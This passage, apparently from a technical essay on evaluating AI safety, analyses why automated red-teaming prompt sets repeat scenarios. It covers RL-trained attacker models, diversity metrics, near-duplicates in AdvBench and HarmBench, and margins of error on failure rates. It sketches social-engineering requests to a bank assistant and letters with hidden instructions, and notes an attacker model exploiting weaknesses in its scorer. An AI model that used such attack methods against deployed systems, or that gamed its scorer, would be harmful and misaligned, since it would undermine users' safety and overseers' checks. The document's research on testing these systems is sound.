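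Padmakumar and colleagues see this as a strength, because varied briefs led to varied attacks. But it also means the seeds limit the variety. One hundred examples and 20 disguises make 2,000 combinations, though a tester who reads them all will see only 100 examples. Every brief also describes a user who is hiding a bad intention, so none describes a sincere requester such as Daniel Marsh or the honest customer with the uploaded letter.

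Errors in the seeds also carry over into the attacks. For some goals, the step that wrote the seeds changed important details, so the attacks aimed at something other than what the scoring software checked for. None of those attacks succeeded, whether or not the attacking model had received special training. A narrow setting in the seeds could plausibly carry over in the same way and confine the attacks to that setting.

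A small, direct test could show whether the example prompt causes the repetition. The bank could give one generator the same instruction with the Daniel Marsh prompt as an example, with the Colin Tranter prompt as an example, and with no example, then collect 100 prompts from each version. If family emergencies are common only in the first group, the Marsh example is the cause. If they dominate all three groups, the generator tends to produce them even without that example.

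### Attackers trained for success

Some red teams use reinforcement learning to train a generator to write attack prompts. The target model replies to each prompt, a classifier estimates how likely the reply is to be harmful, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. The objective is often the same as in preference training, except that the score comes from the classifier instead of raters.

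The formula from earlier therefore applies again, this time without any typicality bias. Suppose family emergencies get an average score of 0.9 from the bank's assistant and debt collectors get 0.6. Suppose also that the attacker starts by writing equal numbers of both, and that β is 0.1. After ideal training, the emergencies are exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, times as common. Debt collectors make up only 5 per cent of the attacks, even though they work often enough that the bank would urgently want to know about them.

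Real training can be worse than the ideal because it gives an attacker model little incentive to explore once it has found something that works. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) compares three earlier methods. The first rewards success alone, and it produced nearly identical prompts. The second adds a reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones, and the third is designed to produce every kind of successful prompt in proportion to its reward. In the paper's examples, each method still settled on a single category of harm. The third method's was privacy, and every prompt asked how to find out where somebody lives or is. The sets from the second and third methods still scored as fairly diverse on the usual measure, which compares prompts by their overall meaning.

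Yun and colleagues' own method, Active Attacks, periodically trains the target to refuse the successful prompts found so far, so that these stop earning a reward. It then resets the attacker to its original state and lets it search again. After several rounds, the attacker had found prompts in six of the classifier's 11 hazard categories, and the extra training added about 6 per cent to the running time.

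The attacks spread out once the familiar ones stopped earning reward, which is good evidence that the reward causes the repetition. The third earlier method also missed attacks that Active Attacks found. When Yun and colleagues trained a small model to refuse the earlier method's prompts, 31 per cent of the prompts from Active Attacks still got through. When they trained it on the prompts from Active Attacks instead, only 0.07 per cent of the earlier method's prompts did. The 31 per cent figure varied widely between the three runs, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, but the average over four target models was similar, at 28 per cent. A bank that repaired its assistant using only prompts about family emergencies might likewise leave it vulnerable to other scenarios.

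The six categories are limited evidence. The attacker had 1.5 billion parameters and the targets between 1.5 and 7 billion, all far smaller than the models that companies now deploy. The prompts are mostly single bare questions, so a prompt in a new category of harm does not necessarily describe a new situation with a requester and a product. The classifier also labelled some harmless questions as attacks, including a printed example about how doctors treat tetanus, which counted towards the six categories.

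Padmakumar and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to attack other models, and its success rate on its training goals rose from 34 to 85 per cent. The training did not by itself make successful attacks more diverse, and the untrained model's were slightly more varied on average. Among the trained models, however, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks, which suggests that success does not always come from repeating a trick.

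The briefs may explain why this attacker didn't collapse as badly as the ones Yun and colleagues tested. Each attack had to start from an assigned goal, example and disguise, so the attacker could not return to the same harm every time. In early trials, Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker on a single goal and rewarded it directly with the scoring software. Its attacks were simpler, and it exploited weaknesses in the scoring more often.

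They also tried an extra reward for attacks that differed from a reference set. In one configuration, this made the successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's and raised the success rate on unfamiliar goals, but slightly lowered it on familiar ones. In another, training broke down and the model produced very few successful attacks. All these results come from single runs, so the slight loss of diversity and the mixed effect of the extra reward could both be due to chance. The two studies support the idea that seeking success is a cause of repetition, but the strength of the effect depends heavily on how much freedom the attacker has to choose its own situation.

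### Refusals and filters

Refusals and filtering can also reduce the variety of scenarios. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write an attack can look like one. If the generator refuses openly criminal scenarios more often than sympathetic ones, the sympathetic ones will make up more of the set. Filters for realism, quality or success may then remove some kinds of prompts more often than others.

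Even moderate differences in how often prompts are refused or filtered out add up. Suppose the bank asks for 100 prompts about relatives and 100 about impostors who claim to work at the bank. The generator refuses to write 5 of the prompts about relatives and 60 of those about impostors. A realism filter then passes 90 per cent of the remaining prompts about relatives and half of those about impostors. This leaves about 86 prompts about relatives and 20 about impostors, so the even split has become 81 per cent to 19 per cent, although neither step was meant to change the mix.

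How often this happens in practice is unknown. Padmakumar and colleagues showed that a safety-trained model could learn to act as the attacker, but they did not measure which scenarios it avoided, and they leave the effect of safety training to future work. Diao and colleagues used a generator with weak safety training, which should refuse less often, but their filter for success could still narrow the range of scenarios.

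Some indirect evidence suggests that realism filters can favor ordinary situations over unusual ones. Kissane and colleagues found that one of their judges was biased against real but harmful conversations. A filter with that bias would throw out genuine but unusual situations and keep ordinary ones. Ahlqvist and colleagues also saw that more realistic audits lost some of their original purpose.

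Filters for quality may have a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from language models, including models that act as judges. The scores agreed markedly less with the human ratings among answers that people considered about equally good. Some of that drop is inevitable, because any correlation weakens when the items differ little. But if a judge consistently gives one kind of answer higher scores than others that are equally good, a filter that keeps the top scorers will keep selecting that kind. The bank's judge might always score a worried son above a polite debt collector, and reviewers who see only the surviving prompts would not know that any prompts about debt collectors had been generated.

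A tester can find out which step removes a scenario by saving the refusals and rejected drafts and sorting them by scenario in the same way as the final set. If half of the requests to the generator involve impostors but only a fifth of the finished prompts do, the tester can use these records to see where the others were removed.

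## Measuring repetition in a set of prompts

The usual measures of repetition compare words or subject matter rather than situations. These three messages to the bank's assistant show the difference.

| Sender | Message |
|---|---|
| Daniel, Helen's son | My mum is in hospital. Could you tell me her balance so that I can pay her care home? |
| Tom, another customer's grandson | Grandad lost his wallet at the airport. Is there still money on the old man's card? |
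| Joan, who claims to be Helen's solicitor | My client is in hospital. Could you tell me her balance so that I can pay her care home? |

Daniel's and Tom's messages use the same scenario template. Joan's message differs from Daniel's by one word, but the assistant now has to decide how far to trust a professional's claim of authority. A good measure of repeated scenarios would group Daniel's message with Tom's and keep Joan's separate.

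### Shared words

The simplest check looks for identical texts, ignoring capitals and spacing. It catches pasted copies but misses the repetition between the Daniel and Tom prompts. If it compares only the customers' messages, it can also remove prompts that differ in important ways. For example, the control for the Colin Tranter test has the same messages but a different account record, which reverses the right answer. The check should therefore compare whole prompts, including instructions and records.

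Near-duplicate checks allow for small changes. A common one compares bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words. If A and B are the sets of bigrams in two messages, then

similarity = (number of bigrams in both A and B) / (number in A or B)

Daniel's and Joan's messages have 18 bigrams each and share 16, so their similarity is 16/20, or 0.8. Daniel's and Tom's share none and score 0. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an automated red-teaming method, *Jailbreak-Zero*, that counts a successful prompt as new only if its bigram similarity to every earlier one is below one third. They chose this limit by inspecting examples. With that limit and the formula above, a tester who already had Daniel's prompt would keep Tom's and discard Joan's, when they should do the opposite.

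Self-BLEU uses longer sequences too. BLEU was designed to score machine translations against human ones. For two texts a and b, let pₙ be the share of n-word sequences in a that also occur in b. Apart from a penalty for short texts, the standard version is

BLEU(a, b) = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

For Joan's message against Daniel's, the four shares are 18/19, 16/18, 15/17 and 14/16, which give a score of 0.90. Tom's message shares only the word "is" with Daniel's, so its score is 0. Self-BLEU averages such scores over a set, and a low average means varied wording. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages over all pairs of red-teaming prompts and over sequence lengths from one to five words.

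Self-BLEU is good at detecting when a generator reuses stock phrases, but it cannot show whether new phrases describe a new situation. Variety in wording and variety in content can change independently. Shypula and colleagues found that, in their programming tasks, preference training, especially with reinforcement learning, made the code's wording and structure less varied without reducing the variety in what the programs did.

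### Distance in meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors u and v align:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two prompts' embedding vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The usual diversity score for a set of prompts is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs.

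This detects paraphrases that Self-BLEU misses. If Daniel wrote "Mother has been admitted, and I must settle her nursing fees", the message would share almost no phrases with his first one, but an embedding model should put the two close together because it compares subject matter rather than wording. It would probably still put Joan's message near Daniel's, because both are about a hospital, a balance and a care home, and put Tom's further away, because his is about an airport and a lost wallet.

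The two measures can rank sets differently. Among the earlier methods that Li and colleagues tested, one produced a set with a Self-BLEU of 0.55 and another a set with 0.65, so the first set had more varied wording. But its embedding-based diversity score was lower, at 0.38 against 0.46. A developer could call either set more diverse by choosing which measure to report.

Average pairwise dissimilarity also becomes less sensitive to added scenarios as their number grows. Suppose a large set is split evenly among k scenarios, with a similarity of 1 within a scenario and 0 between scenarios. The average dissimilarity is then about 1 − 1/k. Going from two scenarios to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 20 to 40 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, show this loss of sensitivity and propose a measure that rises in proportion to the number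 of groups.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested the average distance between pairs and 20 other measures. They built sequences of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only one thing changed: the number of categories (variety), how evenly the items were spread over them (balance), or how different the categories were (disparity). They checked whether each measure put the five datasets in the right order. In the bank's case, adding debt collectors would increase variety. If the set already had a few, replacing half the family emergencies with debt collectors would improve balance.

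Average distance did well on simulated vectors, but on Wikipedia sentences sorted by topic, its rank correlation with the true order fell to about half, on average. Su and colleagues advise against using it. The best measure on this text was Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings. It reached 0.88, where 1 is a perfect ordering, and Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score reached 0.77. No measure responded to just one of the three components, so a tester cannot tell from a rising score whether the generator found new scenarios or spread its prompts more evenly over the old ones.

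The results also changed with the embedding model. Average distance was weak on both variety and balance with one model, reasonable on both with a second, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third. When Su and colleagues used an embedding trained to capture writing style, none of the measures tracked topic variety. They did not test scenarios, but a tester who uses a topic embedding to look for scenarios has the same kind of mismatch between what the embedding captures and what is being measured.

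### Near-copies in AdvBench and HarmBench

Two of the best-known sets of harmful requests are AdvBench, with 520 requests, and HarmBench, with 510. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) looked for near-copies in all of AdvBench and in HarmBench's 200 "standard" requests, which come without context. They embedded every request and called it unique if its cosine similarity to every other request in the set was below a threshold.

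Over 45 per cent of AdvBench's requests had at least one near-copy at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11 per cent did at 0.99. Only about 11 per cent were unique at 0.85. For comparison, Golchin and Wetter drew 520 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and nearly 94 per cent of those were unique at 0.85.

According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced AdvBench, a language model without safety training wrote the dataset's requests ten at a time. Each call showed the model five examples, drawn at random from 50 that the researchers had written. The small pool of examples and the use of separate calls are both likely causes of the repetition in AdvBench.

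*HarmBench* did much better, with 16 per cent of its requests duplicated at 0.85, against 3.5 per cent in a matched set of 200 mathematics problems. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote the requests largely by hand, guided by a summary of four AI companies' usage policies, and aimed to include more distinct behaviours than earlier sets, most of which had fewer than 100. The set's smaller size seems to explain little of the improvement. Each request has fewer others to resemble in a smaller set, but the share of duplicated mathematics problems rose only from 3.5 to about 6 per cent when the sample grew from 200 to 520.

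These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. HarmBench's 16 per cent falls to zero at a threshold of 0.9, where Golchin and Wetter kept all 200 requests. At the same threshold, merging each group of near-copies in AdvBench into one request left them with 207. A developer who reported only the 0.9 figure could truthfully say that HarmBench has no duplicates.

Similarity scores also depend on the embedding model. Many of the requests begin with the same words, which can raise all the scores with some models. Golchin and Wetter chose all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to limit this effect. A threshold of 0.85 would pick out different pairs with another model, so studies that use different models cannot rely on the same threshold.

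The mathematics problems provide a baseline for comparison, which a threshold alone does not, but the baseline is not ideal. A school problem usually contains a little story with its own people and objects, whereas an AdvBench request is usually a one-sentence command, so some of the difference between 11 and 94 per cent may reflect the form of the texts. The near-copies at 0.95 and above are harder to explain by form, and the examples that Golchin and Wetter print are requests for the same harmful thing in nearly the same words.

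A reviewer could choose a threshold for the bank by reading 20 pairs of prompts at each of several levels of similarity, marking whether each pair shares a scenario, and seeing where the answers change. If pairs that share a scenario, like Daniel and Tom, score 0.4 and pairs that don't, like Daniel and Joan, score 0.9, no threshold will separate the scenarios and the bank will need another measure.

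### The Vendi score

The Vendi score turns the similarities into something like a count. For n prompts, the tester fills an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair, using 1 for each prompt with itself, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the resulting matrix add up to 1 and behave like the shares of separate groups. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where a term with λᵢ = 0 counts as 0. The score is 1 if all the prompts are identical and n if they have nothing in common. Friedman and Dieng read a score of m as meaning that the set is as diverse as m completely dissimilar items, so twice as many equally common and unrelated groups give twice the score.

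The Daniel and Joan prompts have a bigram similarity of 0.8, and the Tom prompt has a similarity of 0 with both. The eigenvalues are 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, and the Vendi score is 2.3. If the tester instead enters 1 for two prompts with the same scenario and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues are 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and the Vendi score is 1.9.

Both results look sensible for three prompts, although the first comes from rating Daniel and Joan as near-copies and the second from pairing Daniel with Tom. The two calculations use the same formula with different tables of similarities. Friedman and Dieng present this choice of similarity as an advantage, because users can specify the kind of diversity they care about. But readers can learn little from a published Vendi score unless the developer states which similarity it used. If the similarity comes from a topic embedding, the Vendi score will be wrong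 about Joan in the same way as the average cosine.

### Labelling the situation

To compare situations directly, a person or a language model can fill in the fields of the Colin Tranter table for each finished prompt, then assign prompts with the same values to the same scenario. Labeling the finished text is safer than reusing the instructions that produced it, because the generator may not have followed them exactly.

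Using every field would make nearly all the prompts unique, so the tester has to choose which differences count. One reasonable rule is to count a difference only if it changes the decision the assistant must make. Under this rule, the prompts set in a Leeds hospital and a Madrid airport share the label "relative in an emergency", while Joan's prompt is labeled "professional who claims authority".

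Grouping prompts by label also produces errors. A label such as "former joint holder asks about a payment" would group Colin's final prompt with the draft in which he reveals the disqualifying fact, although that draft is much easier for the assistant to refuse. Adding a field for whether the requester reveals this fact would separate them, but it would take more work and create more small groups.

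Two people should label a sample of the prompts independently, but their raw agreement can be misleadingly high when one scenario dominates. If both assigned five labels at random in the proportions 75, 18, 4, 2 and 1 per cent, they would still agree about 60 per cent of the time, usually on the most common label. With these proportions, 80 per cent agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Disagreements about the rare labels matter most, since a few mistakes could remove a rare scenario from the count or add one that isn't in the sample.

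### The effective number of scenarios

Once every prompt has a label, the tester can calculate the effective number of scenarios, which is the number of equally common scenarios that would be as diverse as the set. This measure takes into account how many prompts each scenario has, whereas a count of different labels treats a scenario with one prompt like a scenario with 750. Ecologists use the same idea for species and call the results Hill numbers.

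Let pᵢ be the share of prompts with scenario i. Two versions are common:

inverse Simpson = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

exponentiated entropy = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum Σ pᵢ² is the chance that two prompts drawn at random (with replacement) have the same scenario. If k scenarios are equally common, both versions equal k.

After sharpening, the shares of the bank's five scenarios range from 75 per cent for family emergencies to 1 per cent for uploaded letters.

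| Share p | p² | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.216 |
| 0.18 | 0.0324 | 0.309 |
| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.129 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.078 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.046 |
| Total | 0.5970 | 0.777 |

The inverse Simpson number is 1/0.597, or about 1.7, and the exponentiated entropy is exp(0.777), or about 2.2. The set has five scenarios but is about as diverse as one with two equally common scenarios. The exponentiated entropy is higher because it gives more weight to rare scenarios. The inverse Simpson number squares each scenario's share, so the three rarest scenarios together contribute only 0.0021 of the 0.597.

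The Vendi score equals the exponentiated entropy if similarity is 1 within a scenario and 0 between scenarios. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that Hill numbers require known shares and ignore how similar the species are, and it extends the Vendi score to the other Hill numbers. Scenario labels ignore similarity too. A supposed colleague and Joan the solicitor both rely on a claim of authority, but labels make them as different from each other as either is from the uploaded letter.

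The effective number also depends on how finely the tester labels the prompts. If the tester splits the emergencies into hospital stays, accidents abroad and lost wallets, each making up 25 per cent of all prompts, the inverse Simpson number rises from 1.7 to 4.5 and the entropy version from 2.2 to 5.0, even though the prompts haven't changed. A developer who reports an effective number should therefore publish the labelling rules, and anyone who compares two generators has to apply the same rules to both.

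The number also doesn't show which scenarios are missing. If family emergencies replaced the uploaded letters, the inverse Simpson number would fall only from 1.68 to 1.63, even though the bank would have lost its only test of hidden instructions. The bank should keep the table of shares next to the summary figure, with a zero for each scenario on its list that has no prompts. The effective number also differs from the effective sample size, which concerns how precisely the set can estimate a failure rate.

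### Covering every harm category

Many developers check the breadth of a set by its harm categories instead. Hu and colleagues define two measures of this kind. Let P be the number of harm categories and L the number of languages. Within a budget of 10,000 attempts per category and language, let x be the number of successful prompts that pass the bigram test for uniqueness. Then

coverage = (number of category–language pairs with x > 1,000) / (P × L)

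Their diversity measure is the average number of topics per pair. To find the topics, they embed up to 1,000 successful prompts for each pair and group them with a clustering program.

This coverage depends on both the attacker and the target, so it cannot describe the prompts alone. The same attack prompts, with the same 14 harm categories, had a coverage of 64.3 per cent against Llama 3.1 8B and 78.6 per cent against Qwen 2.5 7B. More categories passed the limit with Qwen because it misbehaved more often.

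Coverage can also rise while diversity falls. Hu and colleagues trained their attacker on its own successful prompts, sampled evenly, and tested it in English against Llama 3.1 8B. Coverage rose from 64.3 to 92.9 per cent, or from nine of the 14 categories to 13, while the average number of topics fell from 196.1 to 181.9. The number of topics depends on how close the clustering program requires two prompts to be to group them together. Hu and colleagues note that extreme settings produce either one huge topic or a separate topic for almost every prompt. In their tests of different settings, a version trained for diversity always had more topics than the one trained on evenly sampled prompts, so the ranking of those two is more reliable than the counts.

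A set with full coverage and many topics can still contain only one scenario. Suppose the bank tests for four harms: disclosing data, making an unauthorised transfer, changing an address, and cancelling a card without the holder's consent. For each harm, a generator writes thousands of successful prompts in which a relative claims there is an emergency. Coverage is 100 per cent, the wording varies enough to pass the bigram test, and the hospitals, airports, care homes and car accidents could form dozens of topics. But the effective number of scenarios is 1 in each category, and the bank has no information about how its assistant responds when someone claiming to be a colleague makes any of these requests.

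A tester who labels scenarios can still miss repetition by pooling the harm categories. Suppose all the disclosure prompts come from relatives, all the transfer prompts from supposed colleagues, all the address changes from former joint holders and all the card cancellations from debt collectors. With equal numbers of each, the effective number is 4 for the whole set but 1 within each category, and the set covers only four of the 16 combinations of harm and scenario. The bank should therefore count its prompts in a grid, with a row for each harm and a column for each scenario, and calculate the effective number for each row. Some empty cells will be combinations that make no sense, and the tester can cross those out before deciding which others need prompts.

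## What repetition does to failure rates and coverage

Suppose the bank's tester runs 500 prompts about disclosing customer data, and the assistant fails on 50 of them. If all 500 came from ten scenario templates, the 10 per cent failure rate is much less certain than it looks. The rate may also give too much weight to some kinds of request, and the set may include none of the requests the assistant handles worst. If the bank reuses the prompts on every new model, later models may do well because they have learned those prompts.

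### False precision

If the prompts were independent, a failure rate p measured on n of them would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The 95 per cent margin of error would be about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For a rate of 10 per cent on 500 prompts, that margin would be ±2.6 percentage points.

Results for prompts from the same template are not independent, because an assistant that refuses Daniel Marsh will probably refuse Tom Kowalski too. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar these results are. It is 1 if prompts from the same template always get the same result, and 0 if their results are no more alike than those of prompts from different templates.

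To see what ρ does to the margin, score each prompt 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p). Two scores from the same template have a covariance of ρ × p(1 − p), and two from different templates have a covariance of 0. If every template has m prompts, each prompt shares its template with m − 1 others, so the total number of failures has the variance

n × p(1 − p) + n × (m − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p)

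Dividing by n² gives the variance of the failure rate:

[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The second bracket is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. The bank has 50 prompts per template, so if ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, and the 500 prompts are as informative as about 32 independent ones. The margin grows by a factor of √15.7, or about four, to ±10.4 points.

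The tester can do little about this by writing more prompts from the same templates, as the last row of this table shows.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin at a 10% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | ±2.6 points |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 227 | ±3.9 points |
| 20 | 25 | 8.2 | 61 | ±7.5 points |
| 10 | 50 | 15.7 | 32 | ±10.4 points |
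| 10 | 100 | 30.7 | 33 | ±10.3 points |

The effective sample size stays below the number of templates divided by ρ (33 here), no matter how many prompts each template gets. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes the same limit for a judge model that rates one answer repeatedly. For the most self-consistent model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

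The bank's ρ of 0.3 is an assumption. At an overall failure rate of 10 per cent, it would arise if the assistant failed on about 43 per cent of the prompts from two templates and under 2 per cent of those from the other eight. Published values of ρ vary widely and come from tests of ability rather than safety. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about industrial maintenance with around 45 questions built from each rule, ρ was between 0.87 and 0.91. The design effect of about 40 widened the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. Three leading models had scored within a point of one another, so the test could not separate them.

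A tester can also calculate the margin from the results without assuming a value for ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. If sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ the average score, then

(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. If questions in a group tend to be passed or failed together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10 per cent larger. Grouping can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, and the tester has to check.

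This method estimates the variation between templates, and ten is a small sample for that. A common adjustment replaces 1.96 with 2.26, which would widen the bank's margin to about ±12 points.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, examined whether testers can predict the loss of precision before running a test. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems built from templates, the score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when there were ten templates with ten variants of each. Qiu used pilot results on other questions to predict that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. These are medians, and individual predictions were off by up to 16 per cent.

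The simple formula could not have produced that prediction, because with ten variants per template its largest possible factor is √10, or about 3.2. Qiu also accounted for the limited number of templates the test draws from, and leaving this out caused errors of 13 to 21 per cent. On a coding benchmark, the results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict the typical loss for 119 others to within 3 per cent, as long as the tasks came from at least two software projects. The bank could likewise estimate ρ from its tests of earlier assistants.

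All these margins depend on what the ten templates represent. The design effect treats them as a random sample from a larger population of situations, with the same number of prompts and the same correlation within each template. Miller likewise treats the questions as a sample from an unseen "super-population". If the bank wants the failure rate for these ten templates only, differences between them are not a source of error, and the margin is about ±2.2 points. If it wants the rate for real customers, even ±10.4 is too narrow, because the templates are situations the generator tends to produce, not a random sample of what customers ask. The design effect adjusts the margin for repetition but doesn't correct this bias.

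### No failures in 500 prompts

Now suppose that the assistant passes all 500 prompts. The failure rate in the test is zero, but the true rate may be higher. To find an upper bound, the tester asks how high the true rate could be before a clean result became surprising, with less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. For independent prompts, the bound is the solution of

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is p = 0.6 per cent. This assumes that the prompts are random draws from the requests the claim is about and that the judge never misses a failure.

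If each template always behaves alike, the tester has made only ten observations. The equation becomes (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, and the bound is 26 per cent. The same clean result can therefore mean that the assistant fails on fewer than 1 request in 160, or only that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 4.

The right bound probably lies between these extremes. Putting the effective sample size of 32 into the equation gives 9 per cent. Kaur calls this a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate and the rates follow a beta distribution. With ρ at 0.3, that model gives a bound of about 4 per cent. The heuristic is too pessimistic here because a set with any failing templates would probably have produced at least one failure in 50 tries.

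If every prompt passes, the tester also cannot estimate ρ, because the results don't vary. The value has to come from another source, such as tests of an earlier assistant that sometimes failed. The bank should therefore report the bound for several values of ρ, along with the number of templates.

### Wrong weights

A set with many scenarios can still give a misleading failure rate if it contains them in the wrong proportions. Suppose the bank's five scenarios appear in the shares that a sharpened generator might produce, and the assistant has the following failure rates.

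| Scenario | Failure rate | Share of generated set | Equal shares | Share of real requests (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative in a family emergency | 1% | 75% | 20% | 50% |
| Supposed colleague at the bank | 2% | 18% | 20% | 10% |
| Former joint account holder | 10% | 4% | 20% | 25% |
| Debt collector | 20% | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| Uploaded letter with hidden instructions | 30% | 1% | 20% | 5% |
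| Overall failure rate | | 2.2% | 12.6% | 6.7% |

The assistant is the same in every column. The generated set makes it look good because three-quarters of the prompts use the scenario it handles best. Giving each scenario an equal share makes it look worse than it is in actual use, where letters with hidden instructions are rarer than family emergencies.

The first two totals are both correct, but they measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to define a distribution over attack goals first, so that it is clear what a failure rate measures. Anthropic describes the same problem when it warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on its seeds.

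If the bank knows the real shares, it can correct the total by reweighting. It multiplies each scenario's failure rate by that scenario's share of real requests and adds up the results:

0.50 × 1% + 0.10 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.10 × 20% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.7%

Equivalently, each prompt gets a weight equal to its scenario's real share divided by its share of the test set. Each letter then counts as five prompts, and each emergency as two-thirds of one.

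This makes the estimate less precise. A generated set of 500 has only 20 prompts about former joint holders, ten about debt collectors and five letters, and these 35 prompts now determine most of the total. Even if the prompts within each scenario are independent, the margin of error is about ±4.6 points, compared with ±2.1 for 500 prompts written in the real proportions. The assistant also has about a one in six chance of passing all five letters, and the bank would then conclude that letters are safe.

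*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reweights benchmark results in this way, using estimates of how common each kind of harm is in real use, so a 1 per cent failure rate counts for more in a common category than in a rare one. This improves on a plain average, but the weights apply to whole categories. If every disclosure prompt is about a family emergency, the benchmark still doesn't test disclosure to debt collectors, even when the disclosure category has the correct weight.

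Reweighting cannot correct for a scenario that is missing from the set, because its weight would be its real share divided by zero. Suppose the generator never wrote any letters, which make up 5 per cent of requests. The other four scenarios contribute 5.2 points to the overall rate, and letters could add anything from 0 to 5, so the rate could be anywhere between 5.2 and 10.2 per cent. The bank can calculate this range only if it knows that letters exist and what share of requests they make up. The set covers 80 per cent of the scenarios on the bank's list, and those scenarios account for 95 per cent of requests.

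*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) states this as a formal condition. Testers may sample tasks in different proportions from real use, but the ratio of each task's frequency in use to its frequency in the test must be known and must never exceed a fixed limit. Drawing a tenth of the tests from the real distribution keeps that ratio at or below ten. A test set that a language model wrote from scratch usually fails the condition, because nobody knows how often real customers send what it omitted. Replaying a random sample of real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, avoids the need to weight the results, at least for the traffic that the sample includes.

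### Estimating what the set has missed

A tester can estimate from the set itself how much is missing, but only in a limited sense. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and ecologists use it to judge how many of the animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet recorded. If f₁ is the number of species that they have seen exactly once in a sample of n animals, then

chance that the next animal belongs to a new species ≈ f₁/n

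Species seen once are informative because they determine how likely an animal picked at random from the sample is to belong to a species missing from the rest of it. This happens only if the animal is the sole example of its species, so the chance is f₁/n.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of semi-random inputs to another program to make it crash. The species are the paths that an input can take through the code. In one run on an image-processing library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 paths had occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, with 124.8 million inputs and 95 such paths, the estimate was less than 1 in a million. Nothing had crashed, so any undiscovered crash had to lie on a new path, and Böhme uses the estimate as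 an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

For the bank, each scenario would count as a species. If the tester labels 500 generated prompts in some detail and finds 12 scenarios that occur only once, the estimate is 12/500, or 2.4 per cent.

This estimate gives the chance that the generator's next prompt has a new scenario, which may be very different from the chance that the next customer's request does. If a generator writes only family emergencies, no scenario occurs just once, so the estimate is zero and a set with the least possible coverage appears complete. Böhme likewise limits results about a fuzzer to the inputs it can produce, and points out that ecologists have the same problem when a net lets small species through.

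The estimate also requires independent draws with constant probabilities. Removing near-copies increases the share of scenarios that occur once, and asking for five different situations in a single call has a similar effect. The tester should therefore calculate the figure from the raw output of separate calls.

Even then, 500 prompts are not many. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With probability 1 − γ, the estimate from N samples is off by at most

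1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For N = 500 and γ = 0.05, this is 23 percentage points, so with an estimate of 2.4 per cent, the missing share is guaranteed only to be below about 25 per cent. The actual error is usually much smaller, but guaranteeing an error of at most one point would take more than 250,000 prompts. Scenarios that occur only once or twice are also barely tested. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to estimate the share of a system's use in situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples. If the bank wanted at least 20 prompts for each scenario, its generated set would have too few for the debt-collector and letter scenarios, which together make up 15 per cent of the real requests in this invented example.

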